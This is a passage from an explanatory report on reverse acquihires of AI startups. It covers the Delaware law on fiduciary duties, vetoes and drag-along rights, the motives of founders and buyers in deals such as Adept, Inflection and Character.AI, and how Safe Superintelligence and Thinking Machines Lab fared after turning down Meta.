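Under *Trados*, directors of a solvent company owe their duties to the common stockholders when the interests of common and preferred stockholders conflict, and preferred stockholders must rely mainly on their contracts. An investor who failed to negotiate a veto over licensing may therefore struggle to get one from a court later. Employees who own common stock and receive no job offer may have a better claim in principle, but they have less money for lawyers.

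Amendments to Delaware law in 2025 gave boards a clearer way to protect such deals. Approval by either a committee of at least two disinterested directors or an informed vote of the disinterested stockholders can be enough. Different requirements apply to some deals with a controlling stockholder. The Delaware Supreme Court has upheld the amendments. Cooley advises boards to document the alternatives they considered, deal with conflicts and seek stockholder approval "where feasible", even for a deal structured as a release and a license. A careful board may therefore hold a stockholder vote even when the law does not require one.

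Stockholders can waive claims in advance, as Inflection's investors agreed to do. But they can waive only their own claims, so anyone who does not sign can still sue. Cooley adds that these suits can also name the buyer for aiding a breach of duty.

Disputes over the older acquihires stayed out of public view. Arrington (2012) wrote in *Startup investors may request ‘acqui-hire’ protections* that he knew of a couple of threatened lawsuits, which the parties had settled privately.

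Two former Groq stockholders have sued the company's directors and a former officer in the Delaware Court of Chancery over its deal with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*. They allege that the defendants gave Nvidia the company's technology and engineers without a stockholder vote or a process designed to get the best price. The complaint gives only the plaintiffs' side, but a ruling on whether the deal required a stockholder vote would help settle how Delaware law treats reverse acquihires.

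### Refusing an offer

A board has no general duty to sell, even at a high price. In 2011 the Court of Chancery let the directors of Airgas, an industrial gas supplier, keep blocking a $5.8 billion hostile offer that they thought too low. Airgas was a public company, so the bidder could at least appeal to its stockholders directly. Stockholders in a private startup have usually signed contracts that restrict whom they can sell to.

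A controlling stockholder may also refuse to sell. In *Bershad v. Curtiss-Wright* (1987), a minority stockholder complained that the majority owner had not sold its shares to an outside bidder. The Delaware Supreme Court held that a stockholder has no duty to sell just because a sale would profit the minority. Founders with supervoting shares can rely on the same rule when they vote against a merger.

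Founders without a majority are more vulnerable to a forced sale. If investors and their allies can elect most of the directors, they can replace the chief executive and have the new board negotiate a sale. Some preferred stock also carries a redemption right, which lets investors demand their money back after a set date. A startup that cannot pay may have to look for a buyer, though Delaware law limits how much a company can spend on such redemptions.

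Drag-along rights are the main way to make an unwilling stockholder take part in a sale. Founders and investors usually agree to them in a voting agreement, which sets out who must approve the sale, such as the board and a majority of the preferred stock, with or without a majority of the common. Once those people approve, everyone else who signed must vote for the deal, sell on the same terms and give up the right to ask a court for a higher valuation. Some agreements also include a promise not to sue. In a 2023 case brought by the venture firm New Enterprise Associates, the Court of Chancery held that such a promise can be enforceable, but not against claims that directors intentionally harmed the stockholders.

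A founder should therefore check whose approval the drag-along requires. If common stockholders must approve the sale and the founder holds most of the common stock, the founder can veto it. Otherwise, the founder may have promised years earlier to vote for a sale that others choose.

But a drag-along right covers only votes and shares. US courts do not order people to work for an employer, and Cooley notes that the buyer of a whole company in an acquihire typically requires key employees to still be employed when the deal closes. A founder who threatens to quit can therefore spoil the sale of a lab that is valued mainly for its staff. The threat is less useful if the buyer mostly wants the models or the computing capacity.

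Founders of the most sought-after AI startups have been adding to these powers. *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), by Goodwin, a law firm that works on financings for such startups, describes founders getting 10 votes per share, control of the board and their own vetoes over acquisitions. Palazzolo's *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage* reports that Mira Murati of Thinking Machines Lab has essentially a full veto over her board on acquisition offers.

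According to Goodwin, founders exercise these vetoes as stockholders instead of directors, which reduces the risk of a claim that they breached their duties. The rights to control the board do not depend on continued service, so a founder could in principle take a job with the buyer and still choose directors of the remaining company.

### Public benefit corporations, and OpenAI's answer to Musk

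In an ordinary corporation, directors who refuse an offer should be able to explain how refusing serves the stockholders, at least in the long run. The founders of Craigslist adopted a takeover defense to protect the site's community-minded culture, but failed to explain how it served the stockholders. The Court of Chancery struck it down in 2010, in a case brought by eBay, a minority stockholder.

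Directors have more discretion over a sale if the lab becomes a public benefit corporation. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires them to balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. They could reject the highest bidder because they thought it would handle the technology carelessly. They could also accept that bidder, since the section does not rank the public benefit first.

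The law protects directors' balancing decision if they were informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. A founder with a job offer from the buyer is not disinterested, so public benefit status does not remove this conflict of interest, which is the main legal difficulty of a reverse acquihire.

Enforcement is also limited. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty, not the people the company is meant to benefit. In a private company, the stockholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. Inflection was a public benefit corporation when Microsoft hired nearly all its staff.

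A nonprofit works differently because it has no stockholders. In February 2025, a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The board unanimously rejected the offer within days, and its chair, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was "not for sale".

In an ordinary startup, Musk could have tried to win over the investors, who might then have used their votes or a drag-along right. OpenAI's investors had no power to sell the nonprofit or replace its board. The directors owed their duties to the nonprofit's charitable purpose, and state attorneys general supervised them. Musk's price was still relevant because OpenAI was planning a reorganization in which the nonprofit would give up some control, and the attorneys general could compare the nonprofit's compensation with his offer. OpenAI's business has since become a public benefit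 corporation, and the nonprofit appoints its directors.

The same nonprofit had much less power over its staff. After the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. Nobody had offered to buy the company, so the board had no sale to refuse. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days.

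### One offer in three forms

A hypothetical lab shows how the rules combine. The founder has 60% of all votes through supervoting shares. Investors own the preferred stock, which carries the NVCA template's veto over a sale of the company. The board has five members: the founder, a co-founder, two directors chosen by the investors and one independent director. A large technology company offers $1 billion and wants the founder to join it.

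| Form of the offer | Board | Stockholder vote | Preferred veto | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | Majority must approve | Yes, and the founder's 60% is enough | Yes | Founder, preferred holders or a board majority |
| Exclusive license of nearly all the technology | Majority must approve | Probably, under section 271 | Yes, as a deemed liquidation event | Founder, preferred holders or a board majority |
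| Non-exclusive license, waiver and hiring | Majority must approve the license and waiver | Probably not | Not under the veto over sales | Founder or a board majority, plus investors with a veto over licensing |

State law covers the exclusive license less clearly than the charter does. Section 271 refers to selling, leasing or exchanging assets, so it would apply only if a court treated the license as equivalent to one of those. The template charter names exclusive licenses, so the preferred holders would have their veto either way.

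If the founders want the deal and the investors do not, the investors can stop the merger and the exclusive license. In the reverse acquihire, the founders have two of the five board votes and need the independent director's vote for a majority, unless the investors' directors have a separate right to approve licenses. Since both founders expect jobs with the buyer, a careful board would leave the decision to the other three directors, giving the investors' directors two of the three votes. Investors can therefore have considerable influence even without a formal veto.

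If the founder refuses, the reverse acquihire fails, because the buyer wants to hire the founder. The buyer might settle for the other engineers, each of whom can accept or decline. The merger also fails, unless the founder has signed a drag-along right that requires approval only from the board and the preferred stockholders. In that case, the investors' directors and the independent director could approve the sale by three votes to two, and the founder would have to vote their 60% in favor, though the buyer still couldn't force the founder to work for it.

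### Charter clauses aimed at reverse acquihires

Investors have considered closing this gap since the older acquihires. Arrington gave the example of a deal with a rumored price of about $2 million, plus $15 million of stock for a few key employees. He predicted that investors would start to ask for clauses that pooled all such payments and divided them among the stockholders in proportion to their shares. He was a venture investor but disliked the idea. He expected it to prevent many deals because the buyer could no longer deduct the employees' part from its taxable income as pay.

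Newer proposals mostly take one of three forms. EquityZen's *The Death of the "Backdoor" Exit* (2026) describes the first, a wider definition of a liquidation event that would treat a license of core technology as a sale if the chief executive and key engineers move to the licensee. The license fee would then go to stockholders in the order the charter sets, and preferred holders would keep their usual vote. Hutchinson also proposes the second, a veto over any transaction with the economic or operational effect of a sale. The third, which EquityZen calls a 20% cap, works as another veto because preferred holders must approve any deal that gives executives and key staff more than a set percentage of the total, including future pay.

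These clauses would have quite different effects on the hypothetical startup described earlier. Its investors put in $100 million for a quarter of the shares, and its buyer split $1 billion into $700 million of pay and a $300 million license fee.

| Clause | Effect on the deal | Investors receive |
|---|---|---|
| None | Startup pays out the fee by shareholding | $75m |
| Wider liquidation event | Investors take their preference from the $300m fee | $100m |
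| 20% limit on pay | Buyer avoids the vote by paying $200m to staff and $800m for the license | $200m |
| Arrington's pooling | Stockholders divide the full $1bn | $250m |

The table assumes that the buyer goes ahead with a $1 billion deal, which is doubtful for the last two rows. Engineers who expected to share $700 million might not join the buyer for $200 million, and under pooling they would receive only what their shares entitled them to. A veto is more flexible, since investors can waive it in return for a larger fee.

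Hutchinson suggests two further protections. One would let investors start an auction of the company when someone proposes a reverse acquihire, though other bidders would offer little for a lab whose founders had decided to leave. The other, which she borrows from Hollywood talent agents, would give investors a share of the founders' future earnings wherever they went, but a founder with several competing investors seems unlikely to agree to it.

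There is little evidence that startups have widely adopted the new clauses. EquityZen, a marketplace for shares in private companies, writes that they are spreading and mentions "high-profile companies", but names none and quotes no charter. Hutchinson thinks the wider definition of a liquidation event may become standard, but calls the enhanced vetoes "unusual to obtain in practice". NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* lists new rules on foreign investment and data, and financing in installments, in its summary of the latest template changes, but nothing about acquihires. The older vetoes over licensing are better documented and, for now, probably protect more investors.

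Another reason for doubt is that founders in the most competitive AI rounds are getting investors' vetoes cut back, according to Goodwin, although standard investor protections remain the norm across most of the venture market. The startups in those rounds are the most likely targets for a reverse acquihire. One term Goodwin describes lets investors veto only exits that return less than a set multiple of their money. Such a veto might not cover reverse acquihires. If it did, a threshold of twice the investment would have let investors block Adept's deal, in which they only broke even, but not Character.AI's, which returned about 2.5 times their investment.

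## Why do founders accept?

Founders who have explained these deals mostly say that a startup could no longer afford what they wanted to build. The circumstances of Adept and Inflection broadly support this. But Adept's David Luan and Inflection's Mustafa Suleyman were working for the buyer when they gave their fullest accounts, and people in that position are unlikely to name their own pay as a reason. The evidence about why Noam Shazeer of Character.AI and Varun Mohan of Windsurf accepted is mostly second-hand.

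### The cost of staying at the frontier

Luan, Adept's co-founder and chief executive, gave the clearest account in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, an August 2025 podcast interview with Heath. He wanted to work on what he saw as the four research problems left before artificial general intelligence, and he expected each to need a computing cluster costing at least $10 billion. By his count Adept had raised $450 million, so a single cluster would have cost more than 20 times that. Luan said he had seen these costs coming and that they were one of the biggest reasons for the deal.

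He was speaking a year later, when the costs were obvious, but Adept gave a similar reason at the time. *Behold*, Siegler's commentary from the week of the deal, quotes the company's announcement that its original plan would have required "significant attention on fundraising". Adept had also reportedly talked to Meta and Microsoft about a sale or other deal, and its only customers were still testing its product. Siegler suspected Adept had been trying to sell itself and raise money at the same time.

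Adept had cheaper options. It could have sold small models to businesses, or sent engineers to help customers set up agents that ran on other companies' models. Luan told Heath that neither appealed to him. The cost of training therefore explains his decision only when combined with his ambition to work at the frontier. A founder who mainly wanted to keep Adept going might have stayed. After Luan left, the company took a cheaper route and built agents on the models it already had.

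Poolside's founders had much the same problem two years later, when they lost their cluster, but they sold a license and stayed.

### Inflection's free competitors

Inflection had raised far more than Adept. Fortune (2024) reported that it took in $1.3 billion in June 2023 at a valuation of $4 billion. A few months later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inside Startup Inflection AI’s 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft* (2025), Suleyman met his co-founder Reid Hoffman, who was also on Microsoft's board, to discuss the startup's uncertain future. The article adds that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had quickly attracted millions of monthly users.

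Suleyman described the difficulty in a December 2024 interview with Patel, *Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman says conversational AI is the next web browser*. People who talked to Pi aloud averaged 33 minutes a day, but he expected competitors to spend heavily for years while keeping their chatbots free. A startup cannot easily charge for something that Google gives away. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had been trying to recruit Suleyman since 2017 and now proposed that he run the company's consumer AI, including Bing and Copilot. Suleyman called it "an offer that we couldn't refuse".

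Computing power seems to have mattered less to him than to Luan. He mentioned Microsoft's investment in it, but he also told Patel that his group would train models of about GPT-4's size and leave the largest ones to OpenAI. On the day he moved, Fortune quoted him saying that the world already had several cutting-edge models and that the real challenge was turning them into products. Microsoft could offer those products to hundreds of millions of people.

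Inflection had probably not run out of cash either, since its investors seem to have received about $1.1 billion more than Microsoft paid. Siegler writes that the startup had apparently tried and failed to raise more money. A company with $1 billion in cash can still be in trouble if it has little revenue and its next models will cost several times that much. Because the founders left early, there was also enough money to repay the investors, who might otherwise have fought the deal.

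### Shazeer and Mohan

Shazeer had left Google in 2021 because it hesitated to release the chatbot technology he had worked on. Contrary Research quotes him describing his departure as the next step in getting that technology to "billions of users". By 2024 Google had released its own chatbot, which removed much of the disagreement.

The best evidence for why Shazeer returned to Google is Character.AI's announcement of the deal, which Willison (2024) quotes. The company said it had once needed to train its own models from scratch, but many others were now available, so it would use those more and concentrate on adapting them and building the product. This was a sensible way to save money, but it left less for Shazeer to do, since his reputation rested on research into the models themselves.

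The announcement did not mention financial trouble, but Character.AI described the license as a way to get "increased funding", according to VentureBeat. The Wall Street Journal later wrote that the startup had begun to flounder, in a passage quoted by OODA Loop. Neither report gives a revenue figure, so it is hard to tell how urgent the problem was.

Mohan's reasons have to be inferred from events. He was evidently willing to give up Windsurf's independence before Google made its offer, since the company had been negotiating a sale to OpenAI. After that sale failed, Google could give him a deal at once, while a new buyer would have had to start from the beginning. Money may also have been a reason. Dotan and Newcomer write that, according to early reports, Mohan and Windsurf's investors would do well but many employees would not.

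### How a pay package divides founders and investors

Investors do not always do as well from an offer as the founder, so the two can disagree about whether to accept it. Suppose a startup that stays independent has a 10% chance of becoming a $20 billion company and is otherwise worth nothing. It will have to sell new shares to get there, which will dilute every existing stake by a quarter. A founder with 20% would end up with 15%, worth $3 billion if the company succeeds, so the stake's expected value is $300 million. An investor with 10% would end up with 7.5%, which has an expected value of $150 million.

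A large company now offers the startup $1 billion for a license and the founder a $250 million pay package. The startup will pay out the $1 billion to its stockholders.

| | Founder (20%) | Investor (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of independence | $300m | $150m |
| Share of the license fee | $200m | $100m |
| Pay package | $250m | – |
| Total from the deal | $450m | $100m |
| Chance of success at which refusing breaks even | 15% | 6.7% |

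The founder gains $150 million by accepting, and the investor loses $50 million. Even if they agree about the startup's prospects, the founder should accept and the investor should want to refuse at any chance of success between 6.7% and 15%.

The founder and the investor disagree only because of the pay package. Without it, the founder would be comparing $200 million from the deal with an expected $300 million from staying independent, and would refuse too. Even if the buyer put all $1.25 billion into the license, the founder would get $250 million and the investor $125 million, and both would do better to stay independent. The pay package therefore lets the buyer win over the founder at a total price that the stockholders as a group should reject, because their shares have an expected value of $1.5 billion.

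The example leaves out risk aversion, which would probably widen the gap. Most founders have nearly all their wealth in one company, and few people would turn down a certain $450 million for a gamble with a 90% chance of paying nothing. A venture fund owns stakes in many startups and depends on a few very large successes, so it can take more risk on each one. But Hutchinson points out that investors generally care more about their annual rate of return than about the multiple they earn. A modest profit soon after investing can look respectable, especially if the fund is still allowed to reinvest the money.

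In practice, a startup may also partly succeed and sell for enough to cover the liquidation preference, which helps investors more than founders. The founder's package may vest over several years and be taxed as income, and founders and investors both keep whatever their shares in the remaining company are worth.

Mission can lead a founder to accept an offer or to refuse it. Luan thought he had a better chance of doing the research he cared about at Amazon. A founder who expected the buyer to handle the technology carelessly might refuse $450 million or much more.

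### Why would a buyer pay so much?

Luan's explanation is scarcity. He told Heath that there were probably fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant computing budget to train a model. If a company is about to spend $10 billion on a cluster, a very large salary for someone who will use it well adds little to the bill.

A buyer may also want to keep a team away from its competitors. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2025) model this motive in *Startup Acquisitions*. They call it talent hoarding, where a company employs people who would be more productive elsewhere.

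The model has two identical rivals and a startup in an unrelated market, so neither rival removes a competitor by buying it. The buyer closes the startup and moves the team onto the buyer's own products. The team is worth more there than at the startup if it suits the buyer well, and less if it suits the buyer badly. Only that buyer knows how well the team suits it. The other rival's profits suffer most when the fit is good. One rival finds the startup first and can make an offer. If they don't reach a deal, the second rival can make an offer.

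The second rival has nobody left to fear, so it buys only if the team suits it. The first rival also buys a team that suits it. If the team suits it badly, it has to weigh a certain loss on the purchase against the chance that the second rival will become a stronger competitor. It buys when

λ ≥ (V + P − L) / (P − R)

Here λ is the chance that the team suits the second rival, V is the startup's value on its own, and P is each rival's current profit. L is the first rival's profit, before subtracting the price, if it buys a badly suited team, and R is its profit if the second rival gets a well-suited one.

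Suppose each rival earns $100 million and the startup is worth $10 million. A badly suited team would raise the first rival's profit to $106 million, so paying $10 million for the startup would lose it $4 million. If the second rival got a well-suited team, the first rival's profit would fall to $80 million, a loss of $20 million. The first rival should therefore buy a team it has little use for whenever λ is at least 4/20, or 20%.

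Hoarding can hurt consumers, who lose the startup's product, though sometimes the buyer becomes efficient enough to make up for that loss. It can also lead to more layoffs in a downturn, when companies worry less about who else might hire the team. The model applies much more to people than to technology, because a buyer with little use for a piece of software can license it to a rival and share the gain, but it cannot resell its engineers.

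The model fits the large AI deals poorly in some respects. In its basic version, the buyer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the founder receives only V, the value of staying independent. That is hard to reconcile with a market in which Heath could joke to Luan that Adept's $450 million was now the price of one researcher. When Benkert and colleagues give the founder more bargaining power, hoarding becomes less likely because it costs too much. It also becomes less likely when both rivals bid at the same time.

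They expect the model to suit young startups that few people have heard of. As evidence that such purchases are common, they cite a Federal Trade Commission study of acquisitions that five large technology companies made from 2010 to 2019 without an HSR filing. About 65% of those acquisitions cost less than $25 million. But Suleyman and Shazeer were already famous, and Competition on the Merits objects that a team worth billions is unlikely to be known to only one buyer. It adds that hoarding people is difficult because they can leave. Shazeer has since gone to OpenAI, and Luan has left Amazon, according to GeekWire.

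Hoarding may still have been a motive. A buyer worried about a rival will bid more for a team whether or not the team is well known, and a founder with two such bidders can profit from that. But the model contains no data on the AI deals, so it cannot show that Google or Microsoft was hoarding. It also deliberately excludes the simpler possibility that a buyer gains by weakening a competitor. Microsoft and Google may have gained this way, since both ran chatbots, as did Inflection and Character.AI.

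### Antitrust or speed?

Scarcity and hoarding don't explain why the buyer would take a license instead of buying the company. Heath asked Luan whether Amazon would have bought Adept outright if large technology companies did not face antitrust scrutiny, and Luan declined to discuss the deal's structure.

In 2024 most commentators thought it was obvious that founders accepted reverse acquihires because regulators would have challenged a full acquisition. Fortune China (2024) could not imagine Microsoft buying Inflection without such a challenge, and Siegler thought that under different regulators Amazon would clearly have bought Adept. Hutchinson notes that Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia are five of the seven largest public companies in the world, and so attract more antitrust scrutiny than most. They are also among the few companies that can spend billions on a license.

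Competition on the Merits calls the antitrust explanation wrong, or at least incomplete. It says the agencies certainly reviewed the Inflection, Character.AI and Groq deals even without a filing, and that the buyer mainly gets speed and certainty that the deal will close. But it also acknowledges that the agencies have to challenge a completed deal, and that judges then tend to want evidence of actual harm. This helps the buyer in an antitrust case, so the newsletter's position is closer to the conventional view than it suggests.

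Andrew Ferguson, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, has also suggested that these deals deserve investigation, so buyers still had reason to be careful after Lina Khan left.

OpenAI and Cognition, both much smaller than Google, were willing to buy Windsurf or what was left of it. Cognition agreed on a purchase in only a weekend, so the delay that large buyers want to avoid must arise mostly after signing, during merger review.

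Regulators cannot be the whole explanation, though. Huxe had already shut down when Apple made its deal, so it is hard to see who would have objected to a purchase. Fortune China describes Microsoft's 2023 offer to OpenAI's staff as an earlier version of the Inflection deal that was never completed. In that case, hiring was the only way to get the team.

Merger review was probably the main reason to choose a license rather than a merger in the billion-dollar deals, chiefly because of the time it takes. That delay also matters to founders because, while a merger awaits approval, the startup's promises to the buyer usually restrict how it can raise money or change its plans. If the deal then falls through, the founder still has to find the money for the next computing cluster.

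## What happened when Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab refused?

Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Mira Murati of Thinking Machines Lab both turned down Meta in 2025, and both labs were still independent a year later. Sutskever lost only his chief executive to Meta, while at least 11 people left Murati's lab, including three co-founders, mostly for Meta and OpenAI.

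Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines in February 2025, and more than 20 OpenAI colleagues followed her. Neither lab had released a product when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approached them.

### What Meta offered

Meta's approaches to the two labs became public in June 2025. Reuters' *Meta Held Talks To Buy Thinking Machines, Perplexity, And Safe Superintelligence* (2025) relayed a report by The Verge that Meta had also held talks with the search startup Perplexity. According to OODA Loop, CNBC's unnamed sources added that Sutskever had rejected Meta's attempts to buy SSI and to hire him. The reports give no price, but SSI had just been valued at $32 billion, and a buyer would presumably have had to offer more.

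Meta did not confirm the approach to SSI. Its spokesperson told CNBC only that the company would soon share more about its superintelligence effort and the people joining it, according to Globes' *Ilya Sustkever's SSI declines Meta acquisition offer* (2025). In a message to staff and investors, which SSI (2025) published on July 3, Sutskever mentioned "rumors of companies looking to acquire us" and wrote that SSI was focused on seeing its work through. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta had offered to acquire SSI while it was raising money at the $32 billion valuation, and that he "said no."

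*Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account of the approach to Murati. Zuckerberg offered to buy Thinking Machines, and Murati said no. Over the following weeks he approached more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees. His main target was Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder who had spent years at Facebook. People familiar with the matter said Tulloch's package could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. Tulloch turned it down, and at that point none of his colleagues had left either.

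Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called this description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous". He said the value of any package depended on the share price rising, and that Meta was not interested in acquiring Thinking Machines.

Stone's answer does not rule out that Meta proposed a purchase in the spring and had no interest in one by August. His point about the share price is also consistent with the $1.5 billion figure, which Jin and Hagey describe as depending on top bonuses and extraordinary stock performance. The figure is best read as the top of a range that Meta disputes. The amount Meta would have paid if its share price had stayed flat is unknown and could be far smaller. For example, a grant of $500 million in stock would reach $1.5 billion only if the share price tripled.

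The evidence is stronger for the approach to SSI than for the one to Murati. Sutskever has confirmed on the record that Meta tried to buy SSI. The account of the offer to Murati comes from unnamed sources, though two news organizations reported it.

Murati could probably have refused even if her investors had wanted to sell, because she reportedly had a veto over acquisition offers. She may not have needed it. Her investors put in about $2 billion in July 2025, at a valuation of about $12 billion, a few weeks after The Verge had reported the talks. People who buy shares in a company that has just turned down a buyer presumably want more than a quick sale. The veto also covers only a sale of the company, so it gave her no say over what Tulloch did next.

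### Gross leaves SSI

Gross, SSI's chief executive, left on June 29, 2025, and went to Meta. Sutskever took over as chief executive and Levy became president. Sutskever wrote that the technical team "continues to report to me", so SSI seems to have lost the head of its business side but kept the person who directed its research.

Sutskever told Patel that his co-founder Gross "in some sense said yes" to the offer Sutskever had refused. Gross was the only person from SSI to join Meta, and he got a lot of money he could use soon instead of shares in a private company. The buyer's pay package seems to have divided Gross from Sutskever, as such packages can also divide a founder from the investors.

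Gross's departure is weak evidence either way about SSI's science. Patel asked whether a co-founder would leave a lab that was making breakthroughs, which is a fair question because Gross knew more about SSI's prospects than any outsider, and Sutskever had an obvious interest in blaming the money. But the researchers were better placed than Gross to judge the research, and if Sutskever is right, all of them resisted Meta.

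Meta may also have gained a small indirect interest in SSI. Globes reported that Meta was expected to take a stake in NFDG, the venture fund that Gross ran with former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman. SSI lists NFDG among the investors who put in $1 billion in September 2024. It is unclear whether Meta's stake would have covered the fund's SSI shares.

SSI was also unusually hard to recruit from. Jin and Hagey report that most of its staff were not well known in Silicon Valley, because Sutskever looked for promising people he could mentor. The company discouraged them from mentioning SSI on LinkedIn, partly to keep competitors from finding them. A recruiter at Meta could easily list Murati's best researchers, many of whom had worked on ChatGPT, but would have struggled to do the same for SSI.

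### The departures from Thinking Machines

In August 2025, Murati's team seemed likely to stay together. Jin and Hagey attributed this partly to loyalty, describing researchers with an "unwavering allegiance" to their chosen leaders. But by their own figures, Meta had contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least 10. If each person approached had a one-in-ten chance of accepting, a dozen people would all refuse about a quarter of the time, even without special loyalty.

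Tulloch joined Meta that October. According to Reuters, a Thinking Machines spokesperson confirmed his exit to the Wall Street Journal and said he had chosen a different path "for personal reasons". It is not known whether he got the package he had refused in the summer. He had faced a similar choice in 2016, when Facebook was paying him $800,000 a year and OpenAI tried to recruit him for a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote at the time that Tulloch was worried about the pay cut. Tulloch did not join OpenAI until seven years later.

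A larger group left in January 2026. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, announced she had hired Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, all of whom had worked at OpenAI before. The next day, there were reports that two more researchers were leaving.

Murati and Simo gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati reportedly told her staff that the company had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Simo told OpenAI's staff in a memo that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was considering leaving, that Murati fired him on Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him. Neither account establishes whether he did anything wrong. Simo also said the hiring had been under way for several weeks, so OpenAI was recruiting from the founding team well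 before the dismissal.

Meta also kept hiring from the lab and had taken seven of its founding members by April 2026, according to a Business Insider count cited in TechCrunch's *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain*. Metz moved again in August, from OpenAI to Meta's superintelligence group, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026).

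| Date | Who left | New employer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Andrew Tulloch, co-founder | Meta | Reuters |
| Jan 2026 | Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, co-founders | OpenAI | Kahn and Goldman |
| Jan 2026 | Sam Schoenholz and Lia Guy | OpenAI | Kahn and Goldman |
| Jan 2026 | Ian O'Connell | – | Kahn and Goldman |
| By Apr 2026 | Seven founding members, probably including Tulloch | Meta | *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain* |

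Nobody has published a complete list of departures, but according to these reports at least 11 people left, four for OpenAI and seven for Meta. The total is 12 if O'Connell was not one of the seven. Either total is at least a fifth of the roughly 50 people the lab employed in the summer of 2025, though it has hired others since.

Tulloch reportedly left Meta in September 2026, after about 11 months. If Meta had hired him on the terms reported in 2025 and paid him in equal yearly amounts, he would have received at most about a sixth of the total. The headline value of such a pay package is a poor predictor of what the employee receives.

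### Why they left

Kahn and Goldman suggest three reasons why young labs have trouble keeping staff: pay, computing power and the lack of a product.

Pay is the explanation for the departures with the most direct support. A former OpenAI researcher who was in touch with employees at Thinking Machines said the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise", and that OpenAI was offering some people "insane packages" to return. A young lab can offer shares that may be worth a fortune one day, but Google and Meta can give researchers stock they can sell within months. OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing public offerings at the time, which would also let their employees sell shares much sooner.

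The evidence on products is more mixed. When the January group left, Thinking Machines had released only Tinker, a tool for fine-tuning open models (adapting them to a particular task). The same former researcher said the unclear product direction had frustrated some employees, but that the company had since dealt with the problem. Zoph went to work for Simo, who leads OpenAI's product efforts, rather than for its head of research, which might mean he wanted to build products. On computing power, Kahn and Goldman argue plausibly that Nvidia gives priority to its largest customers, but they offer no evidence that this drove anyone out.

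Many of those who left also returned to a former employer. Tulloch went back to Meta, and Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz went back to OpenAI. Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, the two people Jin and Hagey name as having left Anthropic for Meta, had each previously spent several years at Meta. A former employer knows how good these people are, and their old colleagues there can call them. Murati got a strong team quickly by recruiting more than 20 people from OpenAI, but this also meant that OpenAI knew whom to ask back. Sutskever did not take a large group with him, which may have protected SSI as much as its secrecy did.

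### Hiring a team one person at a time

A founder's refusal does not bind the staff, so a rejected buyer can make separate offers to the people it wanted most. Each departure may also make the remaining staff more willing to leave, because they own shares in a company that now looks less likely to succeed.

Suppose an employee owns 0.1% of a startup that has a 10% chance of becoming worth $20 billion and is otherwise worth nothing. Her stake has an expected value of $2 million. A large company offers her $1.5 million more than her present salary over the same period, and she refuses. Then several well-known colleagues leave, and the chance of success falls to 7%. Her stake now has an expected value of $1.4 million, so she should accept the offer she turned down.

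The startup can respond by giving the remaining employees the unvested shares that a co-founder usually forfeits by leaving early. If a departing co-founder forfeited 3% of the startup, it could double the stakes of 30 employees like this one. Her stake would then be worth $2.8 million even at the lower chance of success, and she would stay. A new funding round at a higher price has a similar effect, since it makes everyone's shares look more valuable.

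Hiring people individually is a poor substitute for a deal. The buyer gets no license to the startup's code and no waiver of legal claims, and anyone it approaches can refuse. Individual hiring is also slow. Meta took most of a year to hire seven founding members, and OpenAI hired four other people, so neither company got a working team as Google did from Windsurf.

Investors have more reason to worry, because when staff leave one by one, the startup gets no license fee to share with its stockholders and has to replace the people it lost. If a founder refuses a deal, investors may still see key staff leave, as they feared, but without the money a deal usually brings.

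The former OpenAI researcher suggested that Simo saw a chance to hinder Murati's fundraising, since venture capitalists dislike founding teams breaking up. This is one unnamed person's guess, but the timing fits. Thinking Machines was discussing a new round at a $50 billion valuation in late 2025, and by September 2026 the figure under discussion was about $40 billion. That would still be more than three times its July 2025 valuation, so the departures do not seem to have frightened investors away.

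One reason may be that Murati was hiring too. TechCrunch's review of LinkedIn profiles found that Thinking Machines had apparently recruited more researchers from Meta than from any other employer. They include Soumith Chintala, who co-founded PyTorch, the software framework behind most AI research. He left Meta in late 2025 after 11 years and became Murati's chief technology officer. Piotr Dollár, a former research director at Meta, also joined. Meta cannot stop its researchers from resigning either, and a well-funded startup can offer them a larger share of a smaller company.

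### Where both labs stand

Thinking Machines has slowly begun to show what it is building. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that Murati previewed what the lab calls interaction models in June 2026, during her first major public appearance in 18 months. She also argued that the AI industry has too few structural checks, though her own reported veto gives her an unusually unchecked say over whether her company is sold.

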